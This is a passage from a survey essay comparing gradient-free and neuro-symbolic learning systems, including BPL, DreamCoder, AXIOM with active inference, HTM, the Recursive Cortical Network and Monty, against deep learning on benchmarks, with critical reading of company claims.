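| Polis and Ilin's network | 2.5% | 21.0% | 1.8% | – |

BPL kept a large lead when the attention network was trained on five alphabets and had a 21% error rate. Adding rotated characters cut that to 4.9%, close to BPL. Lake and colleagues object that rotation gives a network far more characters than people ever see. But it requires no new drawings, only the assumption that a rotated character counts as a different one, and BPL also has many built-in assumptions. So on classification, programs keep their advantage only when there is very little data and it isn't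 augmented in this way.

The other tasks attracted less work. Feinman and Lake (2020), in *Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling*, kept BPL's overall drawing procedure but let neural networks learn the strokes and how they fit together. Their single model handled four of the five tasks, with a 5.7% error rate on classification. It used gradient descent to fit strokes to an image. Liang, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2022), in *Drawing out of Distribution with Neuro-Symbolic Generative Models*, built a system that learned to draw from images alone, without pen recordings. Some later tests of these tasks are also easier. *Latent Representation Matters* (2024) holds back only three characters per alphabet, so its models have already seen the rest of each alphabet.

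Meanwhile, many researchers moved to other benchmarks. *OmniPrint* (Sun, Tu and Guyon, 2022) offered a replacement dataset because recent methods were almost perfect on the usual form of Omniglot, which could no longer separate good methods from better ones.

### DreamCoder

BPL's designers decided in advance that characters consist of strokes. In *DreamCoder*, Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) tried to make a system that builds its own vocabulary. DreamCoder starts with a small programming language and a set of problems, typically 100 to 200, and cycles through three phases.

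In the *wake* phase, DreamCoder tries to solve the problems. A neural network takes the examples for a problem and estimates which building blocks the solution will need. DreamCoder then tries programs in decreasing order of the probability the network gives them, and keeps up to five of the most probable ones that solve the problem.

In the *abstraction* phase, DreamCoder looks for code worth reusing. Suppose it has found one program that doubles every number in a list and another that subtracts one from every number. Both contain the same loop, but this is hard to see in the raw code, so DreamCoder rewrites the programs in many equivalent ways until the common part appears. This pair has about 10¹⁴ rewritings, which a compact data structure can represent after a few minutes of computation. DreamCoder then adds the loop to its library as a new block, known to programmers as *map*, if doing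 so shortens the library and the solutions taken together. This criterion is again minimum description length, applied to a whole collection of programs.

DreamCoder trains the network in the *dreaming* phase. A couple of hundred problems are too few for that, so it also writes random programs with its current library, runs them to create new problems, and solves those. The training set is half real problems and half invented ones. As the library grows, the invented problems become more like the real ones.

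The library makes solutions shorter but adds options at every step, and the network offsets this by ruling most of them out. DreamCoder took less than 10 minutes to find a program for sorting a list, which uses five calls to its library. The same program needs 32 calls in the starting language, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute force would take more than 10⁷² years to find it.

They tested the system in eight domains. With 10 minutes per problem, it solved 3.7% of 108 text-editing problems from a 2017 competition before learning and 79.6% after. With the competition's allowance of an hour on eight processors per problem, it solved 84.3%. The best competition entrant, a conventional solver with no learned library, solved 82.4%. The system solved nearly all the held-out problems in drawing pictures and building block towers, where no alternative method solved more than 60%. It also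 recovered 93% of 60 physical laws and identities from numerical data, and in the process invented vector operations and a general inverse-square law. Training usually took about a day on 20 to 100 processors.

DreamCoder relies only partly on gradient descent. Its search and library-building use no gradients, but gradient descent trains the network that orders the search and fits the numerical constants in its equations. When Ellis and colleagues removed each part in turn, the full system always solved the most held-out problems. Search without any learning solved fewer, even with 24 hours per problem and up to 400 million programs tried. The network also led to deeper libraries, so it affects the symbolic part of the system too.

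According to *VeriBase* (2026), Stitch later made the abstraction step faster by finding shared code more efficiently, LILO combines Stitch with a language model that searches by writing programs and also documents the library, and other systems now build libraries of mathematical lemmas in the same way.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Most recent systems replace DreamCoder's small network with a language model that writes the candidate programs. In *PoE-World* (2025), by Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, the language model writes hundreds of short programs, each describing one aspect of a video game, such as "if the player touches a skull, the player dies". Gradient-based optimisation then weights the programs, and the system discards those with little weight. It plans its moves by simulating the game with the remaining programs.

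PoE-World started from a demonstration of under 1,000 frames and had at most 3,000 steps of its own play. In the Atari game Pong, it lost by 12 points on average. PPO, a standard deep reinforcement-learning method, lost by 21 points after 100,000 steps, needed over a million to overtake PoE-World, and won by 17 after 20 million. In Montezuma's Revenge, which is known to be hard for such methods, PoE-World collected the first key and PPO never scored. However, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind-Studio* that PoE-World predicted the next state of Montezuma's Revenge correctly only 0.3% of the time. Their own system, in which a language model writes one complete simulator, reached 48.7%. PoE-World's score in the game probably reflects a few useful rules more than an accurate model of it.

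*Code to Control* (2026) skips the simulator and has a language model write and revise the controller directly. It outscored PPO trained for 100,000 steps on all six Atari games tested, and still led on half of them when PPO had much more training. The revisions were erratic, with the score falling by more than a quarter from the previous episode in 28% of episodes, so the system has to keep its best version.

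The gains from adding explicit Bayesian inference to a language model are easier to isolate. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model as its prior over programs and asks the user for the output of whichever input would best separate the remaining candidates. The number of questions it needs grows only logarithmically as the correct program's prior probability falls. On CodeARC, a benchmark for recovering hidden functions, the system was up to 22 percentage points more accurate than the same kind of model working alone, and it used fewer examples.

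*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) returns to Tenenbaum's original question of how people learn concepts. Each hypothesis in its model is an English description paired with a Python program. GPT-4 proposes new hypotheses, and sequential Monte Carlo updates them. The model was compared with human results on 250 list-processing rules. With five proposals per example, it predicted which rules people find hard far better than an earlier symbolic system that searched up to 500,000 programs. The language model alone did not fit the human data.

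Their model also reproduced a human mistake, which is to let the order of the data change the answer. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same answer in any order. People who see 30, 31, 33 first tend to settle on "numbers around 30" and keep that answer even after seeing 24, 21, 36 and 39. A learner with only a few dozen hypotheses does the same, because it may already have dropped "multiples of 3". This is good evidence about how people might approximate Bayesian inference, but weaker evidence for replacing gradient learning, since the proposals come from a network trained on an enormous amount of human text, and Piriyakulkij and colleagues say their method cannot learn anything that the pretrained model does not already understand.

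*Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) is the clearest recent success for search without a neural network. It introduces a small language for controlling game characters and enumerates programs in that language on a laptop processor. Across a benchmark of 14 games, this search beat a language-model coding agent. The best results came from combining the two, with the agent sketching the program and the search filling in the gaps.

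### Do the hand-built primitives supply the answer?

Critics object that the designers of these experiments supply much of what there is to learn about characters when they tell a system that characters consist of pen strokes and give it a short list of ways to join them. *A Theory of Human-Like Few-Shot Learning* (2023) provides some evidence for this objection. Its method splits each character into strokes, fits a curve to each stroke and compares the curves with a hand-written distance formula. This was enough to reach a 7.75% error rate on the 20-way task, slightly better than the 2015 Siamese network.

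The strokes can't be the whole explanation, because BPL's errors more than tripled without its learned knowledge of variation. But other results weaken the claim that its particular structure is necessary. *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* (2024) presents a model with no background training that matches BPL at drawing new examples, though its classification is only good. In 2019 Lake and colleagues called strong built-in assumptions controversial but so far necessary for learning from limited background experience. Polis and Ilin's results with rotated characters have since made the claim of necessity harder to defend.

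DreamCoder is a more direct reply, since it can learn some of its primitives. In one experiment, Ellis and colleagues gave it little more than a few operations from the 1959 version of Lisp, an early programming language, and a way to write recursive functions. From 20 introductory programming exercises, it rebuilt much of the standard toolkit of functional programming, including *map*. This took five days on 64 processors, about a year of computing time, and people had chosen the exercises, which is also a kind of guidance. In the physics experiment, DreamCoder had *map* from the start.

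*Synthesizing DSLs for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) treats the choice of language as the problem to solve. DreamCoder can only extract blocks from solutions it has already found. The 2025 paper instead addresses whether any language exists in which every training problem has a solution, and proves that an algorithm can always decide this for certain classes of language.

Ellis and colleagues don't think learning everything from scratch is the best route anyway. They point out that children begin life with some grasp of objects, space and other agents, and argue for starting a system with rich general-purpose knowledge of that sort. On that view the primitives are a fair starting point as long as they serve many tasks, as DreamCoder's single text-editing library did. (The competition had supplied a different hand-made one for each problem.)

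The difficulty remains for domains where nobody can write down suitable primitives. Letters are made with a pen, but few domains have such a clear account of how their data arise. PoE-World, which was tested on two Atari games, needs a list of the objects on the screen. The standard detector for Atari games was unreliable and had to be patched by hand for each game.

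## Game experiments: active inference against deep reinforcement learning

*AXIOM* describes an active-inference system that infers the objects on the screen from raw pixels, along with how they move and which of them earn points. PoE-World, by contrast, needs to be given a list of the objects. The AXIOM system uses neither a neural network nor backpropagation. Heins and colleagues built it at VERSES AI, a Vancouver company whose chief scientist was Karl Friston.

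### Surprise and free energy

Active inference grew out of Friston's *free-energy principle*, a theory about living things. According to the theory, an animal acts as if it were avoiding surprising observations, because it can survive only within a narrow range of body temperatures and other conditions. AI researchers use the same mathematics to build agents. Each agent has a *generative model*, a set of probabilities for the hidden states of the world and for what the agent would observe in each state. The *surprise* of an observation is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives it.

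Suppose a slot machine has an untried lever. A good lever wins 90% of the time and a bad one 10%, and the agent considers both equally likely. It pulls the lever and wins. The model gave a win a probability of 50%, so the surprise is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. Here the calculation has two terms, but for a realistic model it is the same hopelessly long sum that makes exact Bayesian inference impractical. The agent therefore minimises *variational free energy*, which is never lower than the surprise:

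F = Σ q(s) × [ln q(s) − ln p(s)] − Σ q(s) × ln p(o | s)

Here o is the observation, s runs over the hidden states, p(s) is the probability of each state before the observation, and q(s) is the probability the agent gives it now. The first sum, the *complexity*, measures how far the agent has moved from its earlier beliefs. The second, the *accuracy*, measures how well its current beliefs account for the observation. If the agent ignores the win and keeps both states at 50%, the complexity is 0 and F is 1.20. If it raises the probability of a good lever to 90%, the complexity rises to 0.37, but F falls to 0.69. This equals the surprise, so no other belief can give a lower F. Bayes' rule also gives 90%.

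In this scheme, perception lowers F by changing beliefs about the current state, and learning lowers it by changing the model. According to *Distributional Active Inference* (2026), a growing number of active-inference agents do about as well as classical reinforcement learning on standard benchmarks. Several of these are neural networks trained by gradient descent. Active inference doesn't prescribe an algorithm for minimising F, so AXIOM's avoidance of gradients is a separate choice.

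### Choosing an action

An agent that only avoided surprise might sit in a dark room forever. The usual answer is to build the agent's preferences into its model as expectations, so that an agent that expects to eat finds hunger surprising. To compare plans, the agent computes the *expected free energy* of each one:

G = −(expected log probability of the outcomes under the agent's preferences) − (expected information gain)

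The first part favours plans that lead to preferred outcomes. The second favours plans that would change the agent's beliefs.

Now suppose the slot machine has a second lever, which the agent knows wins 60% of the time, and the agent's preferences give a win a probability of 75%. A win then scores −ln 0.75 = 0.29 and a loss scores −ln 0.25 = 1.39, where lower is better. The agent expects the untried lever to win half the time, so that lever scores worse on preferences alone. But either result from pulling it would move the agent's beliefs from 50:50 to 90:10, an information gain of 0.37.

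| Lever | Expected cost of outcomes | Information gain | Expected free energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known, wins 60% | 0.73 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Untried | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

The agent chooses the lever with the lower number, so it pulls the untried one. This produces more wins on average even over three pulls. Pulling the known lever each time wins 1.8 times on average, while trying the new one first, then keeping it after a win or switching to the known one after a loss, wins 1.92 times.

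*Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) presents this as an advantage over reinforcement learning, where designers often add exploration as an extra component. In active inference, one objective covers both goals and curiosity, but the designer still decides how they trade off. If the agent's preferences gave a win a probability of 99%, the difference in expected cost between the levers would be 0.46, more than the information gain, and the agent would choose the known lever. AXIOM sets the balance more directly by multiplying the information gain by 0.1, which would also lead the agent in the example to choose the known lever.

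### How AXIOM models a game

AXIOM consists of four *mixture models*. A mixture model represents data as coming from several groups, each with its own simple distribution, and infers which group each item belongs to.

The first model finds objects. It describes each pixel by three numbers for colour and two for position, then models the frame as a set of bell-shaped blobs, attributing pixels to the blobs that fit them best. Each blob represents an object, described by ten numbers that give its position, velocity, colour, size, and how long it has been out of sight. The second model groups objects into types by colour and shape, so that what AXIOM learns about one red square applies to the next.

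The third model is a library of motions, such as falling or sliding left. Each motion is a linear rule that computes an object's next state from its current one. A bouncing ball follows one rule until it hits the paddle and then switches to another. All objects share the library, so AXIOM can learn the falling motion from one object and apply it to the rest.

The fourth model learns when objects switch motions and when points arrive. It groups snapshots of events. Each snapshot records an object's position, velocity and type, the distance to the nearest object and that object's type, the player's action and the reward. If a ball has bounced when close to the paddle, AXIOM predicts a bounce the next time a similar snapshot occurs.

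All four models can grow. When a new observation arrives, AXIOM finds the existing group that explains it best. If the fit falls below a preset threshold, AXIOM creates a new group, so it can learn from a single event. This would eventually fill the model with near-duplicates, so every 500 frames AXIOM considers merging pairs of groups in the fourth model. It accepts a merger if the simpler model accounts for rewards and motions at least as well. For example, several separate misses along the bottom of the screen can become a general rule that a ball reaching the bottom costs a point. Removing the merging step sharply lowered the average score in some games, from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt.

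To choose a move, AXIOM simulates 512 sequences of 32 actions, each three times, and scores them by predicted reward and information gain. It plays the first action of the best sequence, then plans again on the next frame, using the best tenth of the sequences to guide which ones it tries. (The paper's formula for expected free energy has a sign that would penalise information gain, but the text and results show that AXIOM seeks it.)

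### Where AXIOM uses no gradients

AXIOM's updates resemble keeping a running average. If a group has four observations with a mean of 10 and a fifth observation is 15, the new mean is 11. AXIOM applies formulas of this kind to counts, means and spreads once per frame, and does not need to store and replay old frames. Motions stay fixed once AXIOM has added them to the library. It plans by random sampling and selection, which also needs no gradients.

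The paper's appendix nevertheless describes the updates as "natural-gradient" steps, because the arithmetic of blending old statistics with new ones is identical to a step along the gradient of the free energy, corrected for the geometry of probability distributions. The same is true of ordinary Bayesian updating with formulas like these. AXIOM still counts as gradient-free in the same sense as Bayesian updating, meaning only that the computer never has to calculate a derivative.

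### The Gameworld experiment

Heins and colleagues tested AXIOM on Gameworld 10k, a set of ten games they wrote with help from a language model. The games include Aviate, where the player steers a bird between pipes; Bounce, a version of Pong; and Cross, where the player crosses a busy road. Each system had 10,000 steps per game, equal to about 12 minutes of human play, and was run ten times from different random starting points. They compared AXIOM with BBF, which learns directly which actions lead to reward, and DreamerV3, which learns a model of the game and trains on simulated play within that model. Both are neural networks trained by gradient descent.

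The scores below are total rewards over all 10,000 steps, averaged over the ten runs. The last column gives the scores for a version of AXIOM that plans for reward alone.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
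| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |

AXIOM had the highest average of the three systems in six games and tied for first in two. Its leads in Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt are far larger than the variation between runs. The paper's table shows DreamerV3 ahead in Cross and BBF ahead in Drive, although the text describes AXIOM as level or ahead in every game.

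As the last column shows, removing the information gain raised the average score in eight of the ten games, though in most of them the change was within the variation between runs. This is partly because the measure counts every point lost while exploring. Still, an agent that learns a model and plans for reward alone is doing ordinary model-based reinforcement learning. Most of AXIOM's success therefore seems to come from its assumptions about objects and its fast updating, and little from the information gain that distinguishes active inference.

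AXIOM also has fewer parameters, between 0.3 and 1.6 million, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. Updating its model takes 18 milliseconds per step, against 135 for BBF and 221 for DreamerV3. But planning adds between 252 and 534 milliseconds, depending on how many action sequences it simulates, so a complete AXIOM step takes longer than a BBF step. Heins and colleagues report that a full run takes about 30 minutes for both AXIOM and BBF, and 2.5 hours for DreamerV3, but their per-step figures imply 45 to 92 minutes for AXIOM.

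### The company's figures and the validation report

VERSES announced the results in a press release, *VERSES® Digital Brain Beats Google’s Top AI At “Gameworld 10k” Atari Challenge* (2025). Despite the title, Gameworld contains no Atari games. The release compared AXIOM only with DreamerV3. A company whitepaper, *Mastering Gameworld 10k in Minutes with the AXIOM ‘Digital Brain’*, explains where the figures came from and adds BBF to the comparison.

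| Headline | Figures behind it (AXIOM v DreamerV3) | Advantage over BBF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% better gameplay | Normalised score of 0.77 v 0.48 | About 60% |
| 6 times more sample-efficient | 3,175 v 24,207 steps to competent play | 5.2 times |
| 39 times faster | 0.16 v 6.23 hours of computing to competent play | 3.6 times |
| 400 times smaller | 0.95 v 420 million parameters | 6.8 times |

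On the normalised scale, 0 is random play, 0.5 is competent and 1 is optimal. The factor of 39 therefore compares the time needed to reach competent play, and it reflects both fewer steps and less time per step. It is also uncertain, since the whitepaper gives the computing cost of reaching that level with DreamerV3 as $25.54, with a standard deviation of $40.08.

VERSES also had Soothsayer Analytics, a data-science consultancy, check the system. Deshpande, Chauhan and Agrawal (2025), in *Verses' AXIOM*, ran AXIOM and DreamerV3 ten times on each game and got scores close to those Heins and colleagues reported, which is evidence that the code does what their paper describes. The Soothsayer report's title page lists Agrawal as a research assistant at VERSES, but this may be a mistake, since the press release places Agrawal at Soothsayer.

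The validators' measurements support the headline claims much less well than their conclusion suggests. AXIOM was about twice as fast as DreamerV3, averaging 475 milliseconds per step across the ten games against 1,027. At that speed, the 3,175 steps to competent play would take 25 minutes instead of 10, and the advantage in the table would shrink from 39 times to about 15.

Deshpande and colleagues also counted how many steps each system needed to reach a common threshold based on VERSES's definition. Over the ten games, their figures average 2,063 steps for AXIOM and 2,067 for DreamerV3, although DreamerV3's figure leaves out two runs of Jump that never reached the threshold. The threshold is low enough that an agent can reach it while still losing more points than it wins, so this doesn't refute the claim of faster learning, but it does show how much that claim depends on the choice of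 threshold. The report also says that DreamerV3's gains in Impact were within 1%, while its table gives 204 for DreamerV3 and 188 for AXIOM.

### A benchmark that matches the model

Heins and colleagues designed the games and the player together. According to the blog post that accompanied *AXIOM*, every game follows one template:

- Objects are single-colour shapes that move along piecewise-linear paths.
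- Objects affect each other only at close range, with at most one interaction per frame.
- Any reward arrives in the same step as the event that caused it.

AXIOM makes almost exactly these assumptions. It looks for single-colour blobs, predicts their motion with linear rules, considers only the nearest neighbour and ties rewards to the current snapshot. The blog post attributes AXIOM's success to this match.

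Heins and colleagues chose Gameworld over Atari, the usual benchmark, arguing that Atari games have quirks unrelated to the research question. In Pong the ball periodically disappears, and in Kaboom the penalty for missing a bomb arrives long after the miss. Gameworld also lets researchers change a game's colours or physics to see how an agent adapts, which is hard to do in Atari. When they changed the objects' shapes halfway through Explode, AXIOM kept playing well. When they changed the colours, it had to learn new object types, and its score dipped slightly before recovering.

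This justifies using Gameworld to test whether suitable assumptions speed up learning, but not to test whether AXIOM is a better learner than deep reinforcement learning. DreamerV3 and BBF are useful partly because they make few assumptions and can cope with a vanishing ball or a delayed penalty. A benchmark without such problems shows the benefits of AXIOM's assumptions but not their drawbacks. A fairer test would add games that violate those assumptions to varying degrees and measure how quickly AXIOM's performance falls.

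AXIOM also differs from its rivals in both its assumptions and its learning method, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Heins and colleagues cite several neural networks that represent scenes as objects, but they did not include one in the comparison. If a gradient-trained network with the same assumptions learned as quickly as AXIOM, the assumptions would explain AXIOM's speed. The BPL experiments on handwritten characters had a similar problem.

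Some smaller choices may also have favoured AXIOM. It received full frames of 210 × 160 pixels, while the neural networks received smaller versions, as their designers had recommended, and mostly kept settings developed for other benchmarks. But AXIOM used the same settings for all ten games. Heins and colleagues could have reported higher scores, since a version in which they tuned the distance at which objects interact did better in nine of the ten.

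VERSES has published the code for *AXIOM*, so outside developers can run it. At least one has put a copy of the repository on GitHub, without results. There appears to be no independent replication or detailed published critique. François Chollet, whose ARC benchmarks also test learning from little experience, told *WIRED* that the work struck him as "very original", according to *VERSES Digital Brain Featured in WIRED and Popular Mechanics* (2025), another company release. His praise is for the direction of the work and isn't evidence that the results hold up.

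### Atari, ARC-AGI-3 and later work

VERSES first aimed at Atari. *Achieving Human-Level Atari Gameplay with Object-Centric Priors and Active Inference* proposed an "Atari 10k" challenge, which would allow 10,000 frames of play and leave out games with very sparse rewards or long storylines. It reported scores only for Pong, where an early version of the system came close to perfect play. The system's worst runs were still competitive with IRIS, a gradient-trained system, but results varied widely with the random seed. VERSES said then that piecewise-linear motion suited Atari games well. Heins and colleagues later left Atari and Minecraft to future work because their method still depends on people to supply its assumptions.

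Gradient-trained systems have meanwhile become better at learning from limited data. In *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (2025), Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues tested a new system on Craftax-classic, a two-dimensional survival game. After a million steps it earned 69.7% of the possible reward, against 53.2% for DreamerV3 and 65.0% for people. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap report that Dreamer 4, the successor to DreamerV3, obtained diamonds in Minecraft after learning only from recorded play. Both systems had far more data than Gameworld allows, so neither result shows what would happen in 10,000 steps, but both succeeded in games far more complicated than Gameworld's.

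ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games that come without instructions, looks like a natural test for an agent that seeks information, but AXIOM doesn't appear to have a score on it. AIX Global Innovations claims in *ARC AGI BENCHMARK* that its Seed IQ system solved all three games available before the benchmark's official launch in March 2026, taking 536 actions over 20 levels. The result comes from an unverified leaderboard, and it is unclear whether Seed IQ uses active inference. The gradient-trained GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard test software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

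The main proposal for scaling up active inference is to stack models in layers, with the higher ones describing larger objects and longer stretches of time. VERSES AI's *VERSES Research Summary* describes an earlier design of this type, renormalised generative models, which links perception to planning in a single hierarchy. The AXIOM team also showed a two-layer version of its object finder, which first picks out the single-colour parts of more complicated sprites and then groups them into whole objects. This doesn't show that the system can play games with such sprites. VERSES also reported, in *VERSES Active Inference Research*, that its robots outperformed other methods on Habitat, Meta's benchmark of simulated household tasks, without pre-training.

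VERSES will probably not take this further, since VERSES AI (2026) announced in June that it was discontinuing its AI operations. Other researchers are still trying to move active inference beyond small problems. *Benchmarking Generative Trajectory Models for Active-Inference Control* (2026) compares ways of generating whole movements for an active-inference controller. *JAXbounce* (2026) introduces a benchmark meant to go beyond low-dimensional environments. The benchmark is again a purpose-built game modelled on Pong, this time with continuous controls.

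## Object-recognition experiments: systems built on theories of the cortex

AXIOM's designers chose its assumptions about objects themselves, whereas Jeff Hawkins, Dileep George and others take theirs from the neocortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain, which handles sight, touch, hearing and, in people, language. They believe that the neocortex uses the same general learning algorithm throughout, and that engineers should copy it instead of training networks by gradient descent.

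### One algorithm across the cortex

The idea comes from the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who found in the 1950s that neurons lying above one another in a cat's cortex respond to the same patch of skin. He later proposed that the brain owes its power to thousands of copies of this vertical group of neurons, the *cortical column*. The Thousand Brains Project, a research group that grew out of Hawkins's company Numenta, treats the common algorithm as an established discovery and says that the same mechanism in every column produces sight, touch, hearing, language and conceptual thought.

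Some experiments support the idea that the whole cortex uses one learning algorithm. Mriganka Sur and colleagues rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound, and many neurons there came to respond to edges at particular angles, as neurons in the visual cortex do. But regions of a normal brain also specialise. *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* (2026) lists separate areas for faces, motion and colour, and recommends that AI systems copy this specialisation. The two findings are compatible, since one algorithm could produce different specialised regions from different inputs, but neither shows what that algorithm would be.

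Deep learning also relies on one general algorithm, and transformers process text, images and sound with nearly the same parts, so the uniformity of the cortex alone is no argument against gradient descent. The case for copying the cortex therefore depends on how it learns. Leadholm, Clay and colleagues argue in *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) that the brain's established learning mechanism is Hebbian, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, and that proposals for how neurons could run backpropagation conflict with several facts of neurobiology.

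### Hierarchical Temporal Memory

Numenta's first system was Hierarchical Temporal Memory (HTM). A typical HTM layer has 2,048 small columns of 32 cells each, and any input activates about 40 columns, or 2%. Two random patterns share fewer than one active column on average (40 × 40 / 2,048 = 0.78), so the system can still recognise a pattern when noise changes several of its 40 columns.

Which cells fire within a column depends on what came before. Suppose HTM has learned the sequences ABCD and XBCY. The letter B activates the same 40 columns in both, but one cell in each column fires if B follows A, and a different one fires if B follows X. These two sets of cells prime different cells for C, which in turn prime D in the first sequence and Y in the second. If the system did not predict an input, every cell in the active columns fires.

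When a cell correctly predicts that it will fire, it strengthens its connections to the cells that were active a moment earlier and weakens the others. No error signal travels back through the network. The learning uses no gradients and continues with every new input.

Critics wanted HTM results on standard tests. In the forum thread *Has anyone tested Numenta on well-known benchmarks?*, one user asked about ImageNet, and another replied that comparing HTM with deep learning was like comparing a racing car with a dump truck. People usually responded to such requests by citing the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark, as in the thread *Benchmarks/capabilities*. It tests whether a program can spot unusual events as they happen in 58 data streams, including server loads and taxi demand. A detector that flags nothing scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100, with more credit for early warnings.

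In 2017 Subutai Ahmad and colleagues at Numenta reported that HTM scored 70.1 on a benchmark Numenta had designed, compared with 69.9 for a detector by an outside developer, 47.1 for Twitter's detector, 35.7 for one from the retailer Etsy and 11.0 for random guessing. The results show that HTM can learn from a single stream of data without a separate training phase, but not how it compares with gradient learning, because none of the rivals was a deep network. In 2021 Renjie Wu and Eamonn Keogh found that the benchmark's labels for the taxi data missed several events as unusual as the labelled ones. Numenta later applied its ideas about sparse patterns to speeding up deep networks, which Ahmad discussed in TWIML's *100x Improvements in Deep Learning Performance with Sparsity with Subutai Ahmad* (2022).

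### The Recursive Cortical Network

Dileep George co-founded Numenta with Hawkins, then left and co-founded Vicarious. In a 2017 *Science* paper, George and colleagues presented the Recursive Cortical Network (RCN), a model of how the visual cortex recognises shapes. They tested it on CAPTCHAs, the distorted text that websites use to tell people from programs.

RCN is a generative model, so it describes how a letter could have produced the image. It represents the letter's outline and surface separately, so it can recognise a letter it learned in black on white when the letter appears in another colour or texture. It builds the outline in several levels, making large pieces of contour from smaller ones. Each piece can shift a little, but links between neighbouring pieces make them shift together, so the outline can bend and stay continuous.

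To read an image, RCN makes a quick pass upwards from edges to possible letters. It then works back down, checking which edges each possible letter would explain. Where letters overlap, it looks for the combination that best explains the whole image, and an edge that is assigned to one letter no longer counts as evidence for another. RCN learns shapes from clean examples of each character, storing a new piece of contour only when the pieces it already has don't fit.

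RCN solved 66.6% of the images from Google's reCAPTCHA, 64.4% from BotDetect, 57.4% from Yahoo and 57.1% from PayPal. Security researchers consider a CAPTCHA broken if a program can solve more than 1% of its images. People solved only 87.4% of the reCAPTCHA images, because some of the letters are ambiguous.

A convolutional network trained on about 2.3 million labelled images read 89.9% of the text correctly, well above RCN's rate. But when the researchers spaced the letters 15% further apart, the network's accuracy fell to 38.4%, and at 25% it fell to 7%, while RCN did better with wider spacing. On a test of reading text in photographs, RCN used about 300 times less training data than a leading deep network and still beat it.

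These results are good evidence that RCN learned the shapes of letters, while the network learned features peculiar to one style of CAPTCHA. Training the network on images with varied spacing might have fixed that weakness. Letters also suit RCN unusually well, because a letter is nearly all outline. On the handwritten characters that Lake and colleagues used to test BPL, RCN's error rate was 7.3%, worse than BPL's but better than the 2015 convolutional network's.

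### How Monty recognises an object

Monty, named after Mountcastle, is the Thousand Brains Project's first system. It explores an object with a small moving sensor, as a person might feel a mug with one finger, whereas RCN takes in a whole image. In simulation the sensor is a camera that measures colour and depth over a patch of 64 × 64 pixels. A *sensor module* reduces each patch to one point: its location, the direction the surface faces, the directions in which it curves, and a few features such as colour.

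A *learning module*, modelled on a cortical column, stores these points in a *reference frame*, a set of three-dimensional coordinates attached to the object. After each movement, it updates its position on the object by adding the distance moved. During training, the experimenters gave Monty the object's identity and orientation. Monty learns by adding new points to that object's model, which Leadholm and colleagues describe as the simplest possible form of Hebbian learning.

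To recognise an object, the module keeps a long list of hypotheses, each consisting of an object, a rotation, a location on the object and an evidence score. Suppose Monty has learned models of a mug and a soup can, and the first patch is a gently curved wall, which fits both. The sensor then moves a few centimetres to the side. It should still be on the wall if the object is the can, but on the handle if the object is the mug with its handle on that side. If the surface there is tightly curved, the mug's score rises and the can's falls. Monty stops once one hypothesis leads all the others by a set margin, or after 500 steps.

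Monty works out an object's rotation by comparing the direction of the sensed surface with the direction in its stored model, instead of trying a fixed list of rotations. This lets it recognise an object at an angle it has never seen. Colour can add evidence but not subtract it, so Monty can still recognise a mug in the wrong colour if its shape fits.

Monty can also choose where to look. It lines up its two leading hypotheses and moves the sensor to the point where they differ most, such as where the mug would have a handle. This raised accuracy from 95.6% to 96.4% and cut the median number of steps from 30 to 28. The gains were small because a simpler rule for following curved edges already worked well.

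Several learning modules can share hypotheses by *voting*. For example, if one module's finger may be on a mug's rim, that module can predict where on the mug a second finger eight centimetres to the right should be. With more modules, Monty needed far fewer steps to reach about the same accuracy. Part of this gain may come from the stopping rule, which ended a run once any two modules had finished, regardless of the total.

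### Monty on 77 household objects

Leadholm and colleagues used the YCB set of 77 household objects, such as cups, cutlery and food boxes, in a simulator. They showed Monty each object from 14 angles, one for each of the six faces and eight corners of a cube. Monty then had to identify the object and its rotation.

| Test | Objects identified | Median rotation error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same rotations as in training | 98.6% | 0° |
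| Same rotations, noisy sensors | 95.1% | 3° |
| New random rotations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| New rotations and noise | 88.1% | 6° |
| New rotations and noise, every surface the same blue | 73.1% | 7° |

The rotation errors cover only objects that Monty identified correctly. When Monty could not tell apart several rotations of a symmetrical object, such as a bowl, the error is for the one closest to the true rotation. The last row is still striking, because guessing would identify 1.3% of the objects and Monty had never seen any of them in the wrong colour.

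To compare Monty with deep learning, Leadholm and colleagues used vision transformers, which apply the architecture of language models to images. To make the conditions more equal, they fixed Monty's camera in one place and removed the noise. After one view of each object, Monty identified about 50% of the objects and a transformer trained from scratch identified about 30%. After eight views Monty reached 88%, though its average rotation error was still 46°. The transformer trained from scratch had 75 passes through the data. With a single pass, as Monty had, it did no better than chance.

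A transformer pretrained on 14 million ordinary photographs learned to identify the objects about as well as Monty but was much worse at judging their rotation. Monty's advantage in recognition is therefore over a network trained from scratch, whereas Monty has the geometry of solid objects built in.

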